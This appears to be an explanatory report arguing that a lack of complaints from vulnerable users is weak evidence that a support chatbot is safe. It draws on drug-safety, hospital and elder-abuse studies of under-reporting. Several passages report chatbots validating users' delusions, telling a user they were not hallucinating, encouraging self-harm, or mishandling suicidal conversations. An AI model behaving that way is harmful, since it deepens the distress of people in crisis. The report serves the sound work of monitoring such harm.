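# Why an absence of complaints from vulnerable users is weak evidence of safety

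## What a lack of complaints can and cannot mean

Companies, hospitals and regulators often judge a product's safety partly by the complaints they receive. A complaint is a statement by a user, or by someone acting for them, that a product or service did harm or wrong. Complaints cost little to collect, and a large number of them is usually a good reason to investigate. Inferring little harm from few complaints is much less reliable, particularly when the users are in crisis or have a condition they would rather keep private.

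In one month, 20,000 people in distress might use a company's support chatbot without the company receiving a single complaint. If that is the only figure the company has for its safety report to the board, what the board can conclude depends on three quantities, and the figure isn't enough to determine any of them separately.

### The reporting identity

The number of reports that an operator should expect is a simple product:

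**expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the number of people, conversations or uses in which the harm could have occurred. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. A report is any record of a possible harm that someone sends to a person who monitors safety, such as a user's complaint to the company or a nurse's note to a regulator. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm produces a report. Reporting channels are the routes by which reports reach the operator, a regulator or a public database.

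The formula follows from the definitions (leaving aside duplicates and mistaken reports, which inflate the count), so there is nothing in it to dispute. The disputes are about what to put in. Here are three versions of the support chatbot, each with 20,000 users in distress in the month:

| Chatbot | Harm rate | Harms in the month | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
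| Safe, with a decent channel | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Harmful, with a poor channel | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Harmful, with a decent channel | 1 in 200 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The safe chatbot harms one person a month and the harmful one harms a hundred, but because the harmful one has a poor reporting channel, both operators should expect about one report every five months and none in most months. If the harmful chatbot had a decent channel, its operator should expect twenty reports a month, and a month with none would be almost impossible.

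A lack of complaints is some evidence of safety, and its strength depends on the reporting probability. If two products have the same exposure and the same reporting probability above zero, the safer one is more likely to go a month without complaints. At a reporting probability of 20%, such a month should make a reader much more confident that the product is safe. At 0.2% it should make almost no difference, and at zero it should make none, because even a harmful product would receive no complaints. An operator who has never estimated the reporting probability does not know how strong its evidence is. In medicine, where researchers have measured the probability, it is often low.

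A lack of complaints is not a sign of hidden harm either, since plenty of products draw no complaints because they are fine. A month can also pass without complaints because hardly anyone in distress used the product.

Under-reporting is the gap between the harms that happened and the harms that people reported. If all harms were equally under-reported, an operator who knew that one harm in ten produced a report could multiply by ten. But there is usually also a selection effect, meaning that the cases on record differ systematically from the cases that occurred. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a selection effect in the public databases that collect AI incidents from news stories. These databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm. Raw incident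 counts, they argue, mix together the same three factors as the identity above, and analysts then tend to read missing data as an absence of harm.

Their own case study illustrates how much a count of reported incidents can differ from the number that occur. They tried to count the US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. After discarding duplicates and general stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers, they then estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations across all chatbots in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

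The estimate of millions is doubtful because it relies on error rates from tests that OpenAI built to be hard, and the company warns that such rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also counts poor responses, a much broader category than the injuries that usually make the news. Still, even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would be tens of thousands of these conversations and only a handful of records.

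The same study shows the identity producing the opposite pattern, in which recorded cases rose while the estimated harm rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations on these subjects roughly tripled between the two years, from 4 million to 12 million. Poorly handled conversations grew more slowly, so the estimated rate fell. Someone who looked only at recorded cases would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation.

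### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person whose crisis, illness, stigma, age or dependence makes harm more likely or reporting harder. More harm raises the number of reports, but harder reporting lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose being in crisis makes a user ten times as likely to come to harm and one-tenth as likely to report it. The expected number of reports per user is then the same as for users who aren't in crisis, even though ten times as many people are harmed. So a complaint count that works tolerably well for a photo-editing app can fail for a crisis service, and comparing the two on complaints per thousand users would make the crisis service look safer than it is.

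Writers often define vulnerability by listing kinds of people. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), a commentary by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author, names patients with severe psychiatric illness, young people and older adults, among others. It also calls for screening tools to identify users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or social isolation. Such lists are useful because some groups face higher risks for years at a time.

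Vulnerability depends on a person's situation as well as on the person. Someone can be well in March and, after a bereavement, barely coping in April. A woman may complain readily about a phone bill but say nothing about a chatbot that gave her bad advice on an eating disorder, because complaining would mean telling a stranger about the disorder. A man who relies on a free service every night may keep quiet for fear of losing it. A profile of these two users' age and diagnosis would not predict their silence, because it depends on what each would have to reveal or might lose by complaining about that product at that moment.

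OpenAI's measurements fit this reading. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because these figures are weekly, a person can be counted one week and not the next. An operator that asks about health conditions only at sign-up and treats everyone else as robust will miss many vulnerable users.

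### Waiting for reports and looking for harm

Safety monitors can learn of harm in two ways. In spontaneous reporting, they rely on people to send reports, as with a complaints inbox. In active surveillance, they look for harm in a defined population whether or not anyone reports it. For example, the chatbot company might pick 2,000 of its 20,000 users at random and have clinicians read their conversations. If 1 in 200 users is harmed, the clinicians should find about ten harmed users, provided the harm is visible in the text.

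*Pharmacovigilance*, a review of drug safety in Oman, points out that spontaneous reporting depends on somebody connecting the product to the harm. That person must then act on it. The operator sees only the resulting reports and rarely knows how many cases went unreported. In an active search, the searchers know how many conversations they checked and can test how often they miss a case. Finding no harm in 2,000 conversations is therefore considerably stronger evidence of safety than receiving no complaints. However, active surveillance costs more, raises privacy questions, and finds mainly the harms that its designers thought to look for.

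Modern spontaneous reporting grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in more than 50 countries prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, for morning sickness and other conditions, and it caused severe malformations in unborn babies. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, a review of the field's history, gives an estimate of 12,000 affected infants, of whom about 40% died. Cases had emerged in Germany by 1959, but the alarm came in 1961, when the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about his suspicion of the drug and the German doctor Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) reports that McBride had noticed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally.

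Governments responded by making letters like McBride's routine. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting a suspected drug reaction, in 1964. The World Health Organization began its international monitoring programme in 1968 with ten member countries. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, a pilot project in 1966, instead monitored patients in hospital to quantify the adverse effects of their drugs, which Yellow Cards cannot do.

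Reporting schemes like the Yellow Card exist to detect signals, which are patterns suggesting that a product may cause a harm. A signal is strong enough to investigate but does not prove cause. For a very rare event, even one well-documented case can be enough to justify an investigation, but an absence of reports is not a reason to call one off.

The FDA, the American drug regulator, warns against using its adverse event database to calculate how often a harm occurs, because it does not receive a report for every event, and because publicity and a product's time on the market both influence whether people report. It also notes that some reports are duplicates and that a report does not establish that the product caused the event.

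According to the FDA's training slides, spontaneous reports are especially good for events that are otherwise rare, and useful for those that occur soon after exposure. They are less useful when the event is common even without the drug, when an existing disease gets worse, or when the harm could equally be a symptom of the illness the drug treats.

A lack of complaints about a support chatbot is weak evidence of safety because its users are already in distress when they start using it. If a user's depression deepens over six weeks of nightly conversations, the obvious explanation is the depression itself, and neither the user, the family nor the doctor has much reason to suspect the chatbot. Thalidomide's harm was far easier to detect because the injury was rare and doctors could see it at birth, yet the alarm still came about two years after the first cases.

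### Why the question is pressing for chatbots

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares OpenAI published in October 2025 still held, about 1.8 million people a week would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both numbers are rough, because the shares may have changed since then and OpenAI cautions that, with conversations this rare, small changes in method can shift the estimates considerably. The numbers also count people in danger and don't measure how many of them a chatbot harmed or helped.

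Surveys of users suggest the same thing. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026). Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. This is consistent with the people most likely to come to harm being over-represented among users.

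These conversations are also private, which lowers the probability that harm is reported. When the user is a child, is very ill or has died, often the only report available is a second-hand one from a relative, friend or professional, who must know that the chatbot was involved. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About a fifth (19.2%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which corresponds to some 8.2 million young people nationally, and 63.3% of those had told nobody about it.

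There is also no settled system for collecting the reports that do exist. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the law as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the authorities that receive these reports have no mandate to pool or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents or encouraged voluntary ones.

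Voluntary databases exist, but Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of them and so will not submit anything. He adds that user feedback goes to the vendors, who treat it as commercially sensitive. A company that receives no complaints is therefore often the only party able to find out why.

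## Trace the steps from harm to complaint

The reporting probability is easier to estimate in pieces than as a single number. Suppose the support chatbot has spent a month agreeing with a user that her family is plotting against her, and she has stopped speaking to them. Before she can complain, she must notice that something has gone wrong, link it to the chatbot, and see it as a wrong rather than bad luck or her own fault. She must also know of a reporting channel, be able to use it, and expect a complaint to be worth the trouble. Someone at the company must then record her complaint.

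This way of dividing the route comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) asked why so few injuries become legal disputes, and split the route into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is telling oneself that an experience has been harmful. Blaming is holding a person or organisation at fault for it, and claiming is asking whoever seems responsible for a remedy. In their example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their breathing as a problem.

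Noticing the harm corresponds to naming. Blaming includes both linking the harm to the product and judging that somebody did wrong. The remaining steps make up claiming when the other party is a company that takes complaints through a web form.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, most potential complaints are lost early. People don't notice the injury, don't blame anyone for it, or tell their friends but never the party responsible. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that making courts easier to use would mainly help people who had already recognized an injury and blamed someone for it. A company that enlarges the "report a problem" button in its chatbot should expect the same, because the button doesn't help a user who doesn't think she has a problem.

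### How moderate losses multiply

The pass rates in this table are invented. Each is the share of people reaching a step who get past it, so multiplying them is valid even when one step influences the next.

| Step | Pass rate, user not in crisis | Harms left out of 100 | Pass rate, user in crisis | Harms left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 90% | 90 | 60% | 60 |
| Link it to the product | 80% | 72 | 50% | 30 |
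| See it as a wrong | 80% | 58 | 60% | 18 |
| Know a channel | 70% | 40 | 50% | 9 |
| Be able to use it | 90% | 36 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Expect it to be worth the cost | 60% | 22 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Have the report recorded | 90% | 20 | 80% | 2.2 |

No step loses more than half of the users in crisis who reach it, yet only about 2% of the harms to them end up on record. For users who are not in crisis, the figure is 20%, the same as for the decent channel in the first example. The rate would fall to the poor channel's 0.2% only if each of the seven steps lost, on average, about 60% of the people who reached it.

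If the chatbot harmed 100 people in each group, the operator would receive about 20 reports from users who were not in crisis and two from users who were. About nine-tenths of the reports would come from half of the people harmed, so even a team that read them carefully would get a wrong picture of who was being hurt. Fixing a single step would help only a little. If every user in crisis who got as far as looking for a reporting channel knew of one, reports from that group would only double, to about four.

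### Noticing the harm and blaming the product

Some conditions leave people unable to notice that they have been harmed. Patients in acute psychosis often don't recognise that they are ill, which clinicians call "loss of insight". A man who believes that a chatbot has revealed his secret mission does not feel harmed, and he may feel better than he has in years. Asking the chatbot may not help him either. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* describes a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, in which a user had asked ChatGPT whether they were hallucinating and it answered that they were not.

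Isolation, dementia and poor health make abuse of older people harder both to recognise and to report, according to *Older people are weak*, a study of how people perceive ageing and abuse.

Even users who notice that they are getting worse may blame the illness they started with, and dependence makes the product's role harder to see. Somebody who gets through each night by talking to a chatbot is likely to credit it with keeping them going, and may give high ratings to the conversations that are harming them. Shame also makes users less likely to blame the company, because someone who thinks "I should have known better than to trust a computer program" is blaming themselves.

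Losses at these early steps are also the hardest to measure. As Felstiner and colleagues point out, a researcher who asks people about their symptoms may change what they notice. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that many injuries people do not perceive will not get into the data, however good the survey. A company that surveys its users will reach people who noticed a harm and kept quiet about it, but it will mostly miss people who did not notice one, such as the man with the secret mission.

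### Finding a channel and being able to use it

*Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, by Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, reviewed 21 studies of why patients do or do not report the side effects of their medicines. In the seven studies that measured awareness, 75% of participants did not know of any reporting system (range 44% to 94%). These are mostly national schemes run by drug regulators, who have had decades to publicise them. Reporting systems for chatbots are much less established. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints against major AI companies in the FTC's database, including some about poor service.

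People who know about a complaint channel may still be unable to use it. The share of participants who reported difficulties with forms and procedures ranged from 16% in a British study to 80% in a Saudi one. British patients described long paper forms available only in English, a telephone line open only in working hours, and an online form that lost what they had typed. These obstacles would irritate a healthy person, but someone who has not slept for four days, or who is in hospital without a phone, will probably give up. A user who deleted their account out of shame may no longer have a record of the conversation they would complain about.

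Patients also told researchers that they saw no point in reporting a reaction because they expected it to go away once they stopped the drug. In two British surveys that Al Dweik and colleagues cite, 62% and 86% of respondents thought only serious reactions were worth reporting.

### Deciding whether it is worth it

A user who complains that a chatbot responded badly to their suicidal thoughts normally has to reveal those thoughts. Research on how often people tell anyone about suicidal thoughts therefore gives a rough idea of how many complaints are lost at this step.

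*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, pools 94 studies of about 1.04 million people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and estimates that 45.9% had told another person. Results varied so much between studies that a new study's estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between 12% and 82%.

Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) report one of the higher disclosure rates in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*. They surveyed 1,074 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives, and 75.6% had told somebody. That rate covers disclosures made at any time in their lives, though, and only 282 respondents (26%) had told a mental health professional. Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely than white respondents to have told anyone. It may be that most people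 with suicidal thoughts eventually confide in someone but few would confide in an institution.

Even people who see a professional often don't disclose serious distress. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had both had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the previous year. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason was worry about confidentiality, and some participants wrote that they feared being sent to hospital. Another 61 said the professional had never asked. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and most of the sample were young women, so the 39% may not hold for other groups. A chatbot company should expect its users to stay silent for similar reasons, since they have even less idea who will read a complaint.

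The people who suffer the worst harm may be the least likely to have spoken up. Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was less common among people who died by suicide than in community samples. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies and found that about 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. The figure was nearly 80% outside psychiatric settings. The cohort studies followed people for nine years on average, so in many cases the thoughts may have started after the assessment rather than been hidden during it.

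Hallford and colleagues found that people disclosed more when writing online than when speaking, so a discreet written complaints form might draw more disclosures than the figures from clinics suggest.

Sexual side effects of antidepressants give a cleaner measurement, because researchers can ask the same patients in two ways. Montejo, Llorca and colleagues (2001), in *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated With Antidepressant Agents*, had trained psychiatrists in Spain interview 1,022 outpatients whose sexual function had been normal before they took the drugs. When the psychiatrists asked directly, 59.1% had a sexual problem. Only 20.2% of those affected had raised it themselves. (The 59.1% is the shakier number, since the printed entry criteria include having developed such a problem within two months of starting the drug.)

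Some patients kept quiet about a problem that bothered them. About 40% of the affected patients tolerated it badly, which in this study meant that they were seriously considering stopping treatment. Even if everyone who spoke up came from that group, about half of the group had said nothing. An earlier study of 344 patients, *SSRI-induced sexual dysfunction* (1997), found a similar gap, with 14% reporting a problem spontaneously and 58% reporting one when a doctor asked.

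Landén, Högberg and Thase (2005), in *Incidence of Sexual Side Effects in Refractory Depression*, studied 119 patients in Sweden and Norway whose depression had not responded to treatment. Interviewers first asked an open question, something like "Have you felt different in any way since you started the new treatment?", and then went through a list of specific symptoms. Seven patients (6%) mentioned a sexual problem in answer to the open question, and 49 (41%) did so when asked directly. Depression itself can cause such problems, so the drugs may not be responsible for all 49, but that doesn't explain why 42 people left the problem out when first asked.

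The open question also distorted the comparison between the sexes. In response to it, two of the 82 women and five of the 37 men reported a sexual problem, which would make men between five and six times as likely as women to be affected. When asked directly, 29 women and 20 men reported one, which makes men only about one and a half times as likely. Women had the same kind of complaint but were much less willing to volunteer it.

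These patients were sitting with a doctor who had just asked how they were. Users have to write to a complaints inbox unprompted, so it probably receives reports of a smaller share of harms.

Some users also risk more than their privacy by complaining. A mother who writes to a company that its chatbot fed her delusions creates a record that could count against her in a custody dispute. Users who fear losing a service they rely on are in a similar position to victims of elder abuse, whose abuser is often also their carer. *Older people are weak* notes that victims with physical or cognitive limitations may fear retaliation from the relative or carer they rely on.

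### Getting onto the record

Elder abuse is also one of the few fields in which researchers have compared how much harm occurs with how much reaches official records. *Under the Radar* (2011), by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging, reports two studies of New York State. In one, interviewers telephoned a representative sample of people aged 60 and over living outside institutions, and completed 4,156 interviews with them or their proxies. In the other, 292 agencies, including police forces and adult protective services, gave figures for the victims they had served in 2008.

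The interviews gave a rate of 76 victims per 1,000 older people in a year, compared with 3.24 per 1,000 in the agencies' records. For each victim known to an agency, the survey estimate therefore includes more than 22 others, which implies a reporting probability of about 4%.

| Type of abuse | Survey rate per 1,000 | Documented rate per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
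| Financial | 42.1 | 0.96 | 43.9 |
| Physical and sexual | 22.4 | 1.13 (physical only) | 19.8 |
| Emotional | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12.0 |

Neglect had the widest gap. A neglected person depends for daily care on the person neglecting them, and may be too ill to call anyone. Dependence can't be the only cause, because the gap for financial abuse was almost as wide, and people can lose money for a long time without noticing.

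Part of the overall gap comes from the last step. The New York researchers warn that some agencies kept poor records and could not say how many victims of elder abuse they had served, so some of the missing victims may have reported abuse without being counted. Burnes, Acierno and Hernandez-Tejada (2019), in *Facilitators and Barriers for Elder Abuse Victims Seeking Help*, avoided that problem by asking about reporting in the survey itself. In their American sample of 304 victims, 15.4% of cases had been reported to the police or another authority. Their study left out neglect and financial abuse, the types with the widest gaps in New York, so poor records do not explain all of the difference between 15% and 4%. At either rate, most victims would be unknown to the authorities.

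Chatbot companies can lose reports in the same way. A user may type "you made me worse" into the chat window and believe she has complained. Unless the company sends such messages to its safety team, it has no complaint on record.

### When someone else has to report

Users who die can't report the harm themselves, and the people left to report it may not know about the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months, while her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations.

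Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. The logs are not enough to determine whether she is right, and they also show ChatGPT recommending a crisis line. But without the friend's request, nobody could have raised the question. The parents then decided not to sue, and her mother, a journalist, wrote about the case instead, so a count of lawsuits would not include it.

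When the user is alive, relatives may still notice things the user does not. The best evidence for this is *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. It removed identifying details and passed the accounts to researchers at King's College London. After discarding duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, the latter mostly from close relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account for symptoms, chatbot behaviour and consequences, and a third rater settled disagreements.

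The raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. In about half of those, the account also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The two kinds of account differed a great deal:

| Coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
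| Loss of child custody | 0 cases | 5 cases |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in insight. People in an acute delusional episode may be unable to recognise or report what is happening to them, so their cases go unreported unless a relative reports them. Alternatively, relatives may report mainly the more severe or conspicuous cases, where loss of insight would be more common anyway.

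Both explanations probably apply. Second-hand accounts reported all 11 divorces and, necessarily, all four deaths by suicide, which fits the idea that relatives report the more severe cases. But hospital admissions were about equally common in first-hand and second-hand accounts, which would be unexpected if severity explained everything. All eight people described as recovered had written their own accounts. Eight is a small number, but the pattern fits the idea that some people can report only after they get better, by which time a monitoring team has lost months.

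The comparison has serious limits. The accounts come from people who found a support group and chose to write to it, so we can't tell from them how common any of these harms is or whether a chatbot caused them. Nobody verified the accounts or the diagnoses. The two groups of accounts describe different people. The second-hand form included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which may have inflated the 84.4%. Raters agreed only moderately on loss of insight.

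Even so, an operator would be unwise to rely on either kind of account alone. Relatives rarely mentioned compulsive use or encouragement to do harm, presumably because they had not read the conversations. They also don't reliably report harm to young people. Twelve of the first-hand accounts came from people under 18, but only one second-hand account was about someone that age. In the American survey described earlier, most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, so many parents would not know there was anything to report.

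### A worksheet for a monitoring team

A monitoring team can use the sheet below to estimate the reporting probability for its own product. It needs a separate sheet for each combination of harm and user group, such as worsening delusions among users with psychosis, because the pass rates will differ. For each step, the team writes down the lowest and highest share of the people reaching that step who could plausibly pass it. The last column is for relatives, friends and professionals, who have to pass the same steps on the user's behalf.

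| Step | Question | Useful evidence | User (low–high) | Someone else (low–high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Would the person recognise this harm while it is happening? | Clinicians' advice on insight; how suddenly the harm appears | __–__% | __–__% |
| Link it to the product | What else would they blame? Does anyone else know that they use the product? | Past reports, and how their senders made the link | __–__% | __–__% |
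| See it as a wrong | Would they blame themselves, or feel loyal to the product? | Wording of past complaints; interviews | __–__% | __–__% |
| Know a channel | Could they name one without searching? Can a relative without an account use it? | Answers from a sample of users and families | __–__% | __–__% |
| Be able to use it | Could they finish the form at 3 a.m., exhausted, or after losing the account? | Trials of the form; numbers who start and abandon it | __–__% | __–__% |
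| Expect it to be worth the cost | What must they reveal, and what might they lose? | Disclosure studies for the condition; company policy on closing accounts | __–__% | __–__% |
| Have the report recorded | Does the complaint reach the safety log under the right heading? | Test complaints sent through every channel | __–__% | __–__% |

Multiplying down a column gives the probability of a report through that route. The sum for the two routes is an upper limit on the chance that a harm produces any report, since the user and a relative may both report the same harm. When the harm is the user's death, the probability for the user's route is zero.

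The team should multiply the low figures and the high figures separately. If each of the seven low figures is half the corresponding high one, the two results will differ by a factor of 128, too wide a range to support a single best guess. The range for the last step is the easiest to narrow, because the team can send 50 test complaints and count how many reach the log.

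## Find out how much harm comparable systems miss, and whose

Researchers in several other fields have measured the reporting probability directly, and a team can use their results to check whether the range on its worksheet is realistic.

Researchers everywhere use much the same method. They look for harms through active surveillance, usually by reading records or examining patients, and then check whether each harm appears in the reporting system. The share that appears estimates the probability that a harm gets reported, and the rest is the share the system missed.

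The operator of the support chatbot could do this with the 2,000 users whose conversations its clinicians read. If the clinicians found ten harmed users and one had complained, the operator would estimate that 10% of harmed users complain. With so few cases, though, the true figure could plausibly be anything from under 1% to over 40%.

These estimates can err in both directions. A thorough search still misses some harms, and those are probably even less likely to have been reported, so the estimated share of unreported harm comes out too low. It comes out too high if the researchers overlook an existing report or count harm the product didn't cause.

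### Drug reactions

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had reached a spontaneous reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Those two percentages imply reporting probabilities of 18% and 2%, so an operator with ten reports would infer about 56 harms from the first and 500 from the second. Half of the studies fell outside that range.

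Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for the more serious ones. Another 19 studies, each of a specific severe reaction to a specific drug, had a median of 85%.

Single studies vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of them had reached the national monitoring programme. The review also cites a study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre, where 71.6% of cases had been reported. Both studies concern reactions that a doctor could hardly overlook, yet one rate is about 18 times the other. An operator therefore needs to know a good deal about another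 system before borrowing a figure from it.

Health professionals have many reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of these reasons. Ignorance, mostly about what to report and how, came up in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time and putting the job off, came up in 85%. In the studies that mentioned ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents said it affected their reporting. The average for lethargy, in the studies that mentioned it, was 33%.

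Complacency, which appeared in 46% of the studies, is the belief that only well-tolerated drugs get onto the market. This belief can sustain itself, because a doctor who assumes that a drug is safe doesn't report a reaction to it, and the lack of reports then looks like evidence of its safety. Diffidence, which appeared in 45% of the studies, is the fear of looking foolish for reporting only a suspicion, even though schemes like the Yellow Card ask for suspicions. A chatbot company's support staff could easily have both attitudes towards their own product.

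García-Abeijon and colleagues found that little had changed since their previous review in 2009. They note that training increases reporting, but that the effect wears off.

### Hospitals

The inspector general of the US health department has tested hospitals' reporting systems twice. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors read the records of 420 cases that a first screening had flagged for possible harm, and identified 302 harms from medical care, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death. The inspectors asked the hospitals whether each harm was in an incident reporting system, and received answers about 293. Only 40 of those had been recorded, so the systems had missed an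 estimated 86%.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. Of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death, they had reported two.

The 86% may be somewhat too high. The inspectors asked roughly two years after the events, and some hospitals may have kept poor records or been reluctant to release them.

The inspectors also asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported. The administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of all the harms reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened all the time. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Even if staff had reported all of that 25%, the share captured would have been only 38%. Most of the under-reporting came from what staff counted as harm, so reminding them to fill in the form would not have fixed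 it.

The second test was HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, inspectors found 299 harms in a sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these harms. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. If the hospitals had missed all of those too, the missed share would be 65%.

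TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons staff gave this time. They did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. They found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and said of 16% that recording such events was not standard practice. Only 8% were events that staff said their systems should have caught. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that several hospitals required staff to disclose only harms that led to serious injury or death.

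Some of the fall from 86% to 49% is probably real improvement, but the two studies counted different things. In 2012 the inspectors asked about incident reporting systems, whereas in 2025 they also credited hospitals with harms found through other surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events in a review of medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. Hospitals found much of this harm by looking for it, so we can't tell much from the 2025 figure about how much they would have missed if they had only waited for reports.

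In the 2012 study, accreditors, who inspect hospitals on behalf of Medicare, also treated a lack of visible problems as reassurance. They told HHS OIG that they would not examine how a hospital collected its incident reports unless they found evidence of a problem during the inspection. A hospital whose staff reported almost nothing would have had less of that evidence on file. The administrators were more cautious. All 34 whom HHS OIG interviewed relied on incident reports for much of their safety work, but 22 said that under-reporting made measurements of harm inaccurate.

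Staff at a chatbot company will face the same problem of definition. If the chatbot politely agrees with a user's delusion, nobody has made an obvious error and the software has worked as usual.

### Whose harm goes missing

Staff report some kinds of harm far more often than others, so their reports are not a fair sample. In the 2012 study, hospital staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms related to catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals often focus their safety work on falls. Some of the administrators worried that under-reporting would steer money towards falls and away from slower problems that are harder to detect, such as blood clots. A chatbot company could similarly fix a single shocking reply that someone sent in as a screenshot but never hear about a user who got steadily worse over six weeks.

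The people who complain are not a fair sample either. In *Relationship Between Complaints and Quality of Care in New Zealand*, Bismark, Brennan and Paterson (2006) took a national study in which reviewers read the records of 6,579 hospital admissions in 1998 and found 850 injuries caused by care. They then searched for those patients in the files of the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent ombudsman. Three of the 850 injuries (0.4%) had led to a complaint, including two of the 48 that were both serious and preventable (4%).

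The second group had only two complaints, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The study also leaves out patients who complained only to the hospital. Even so, complaints to the Commissioner were very likely rare.

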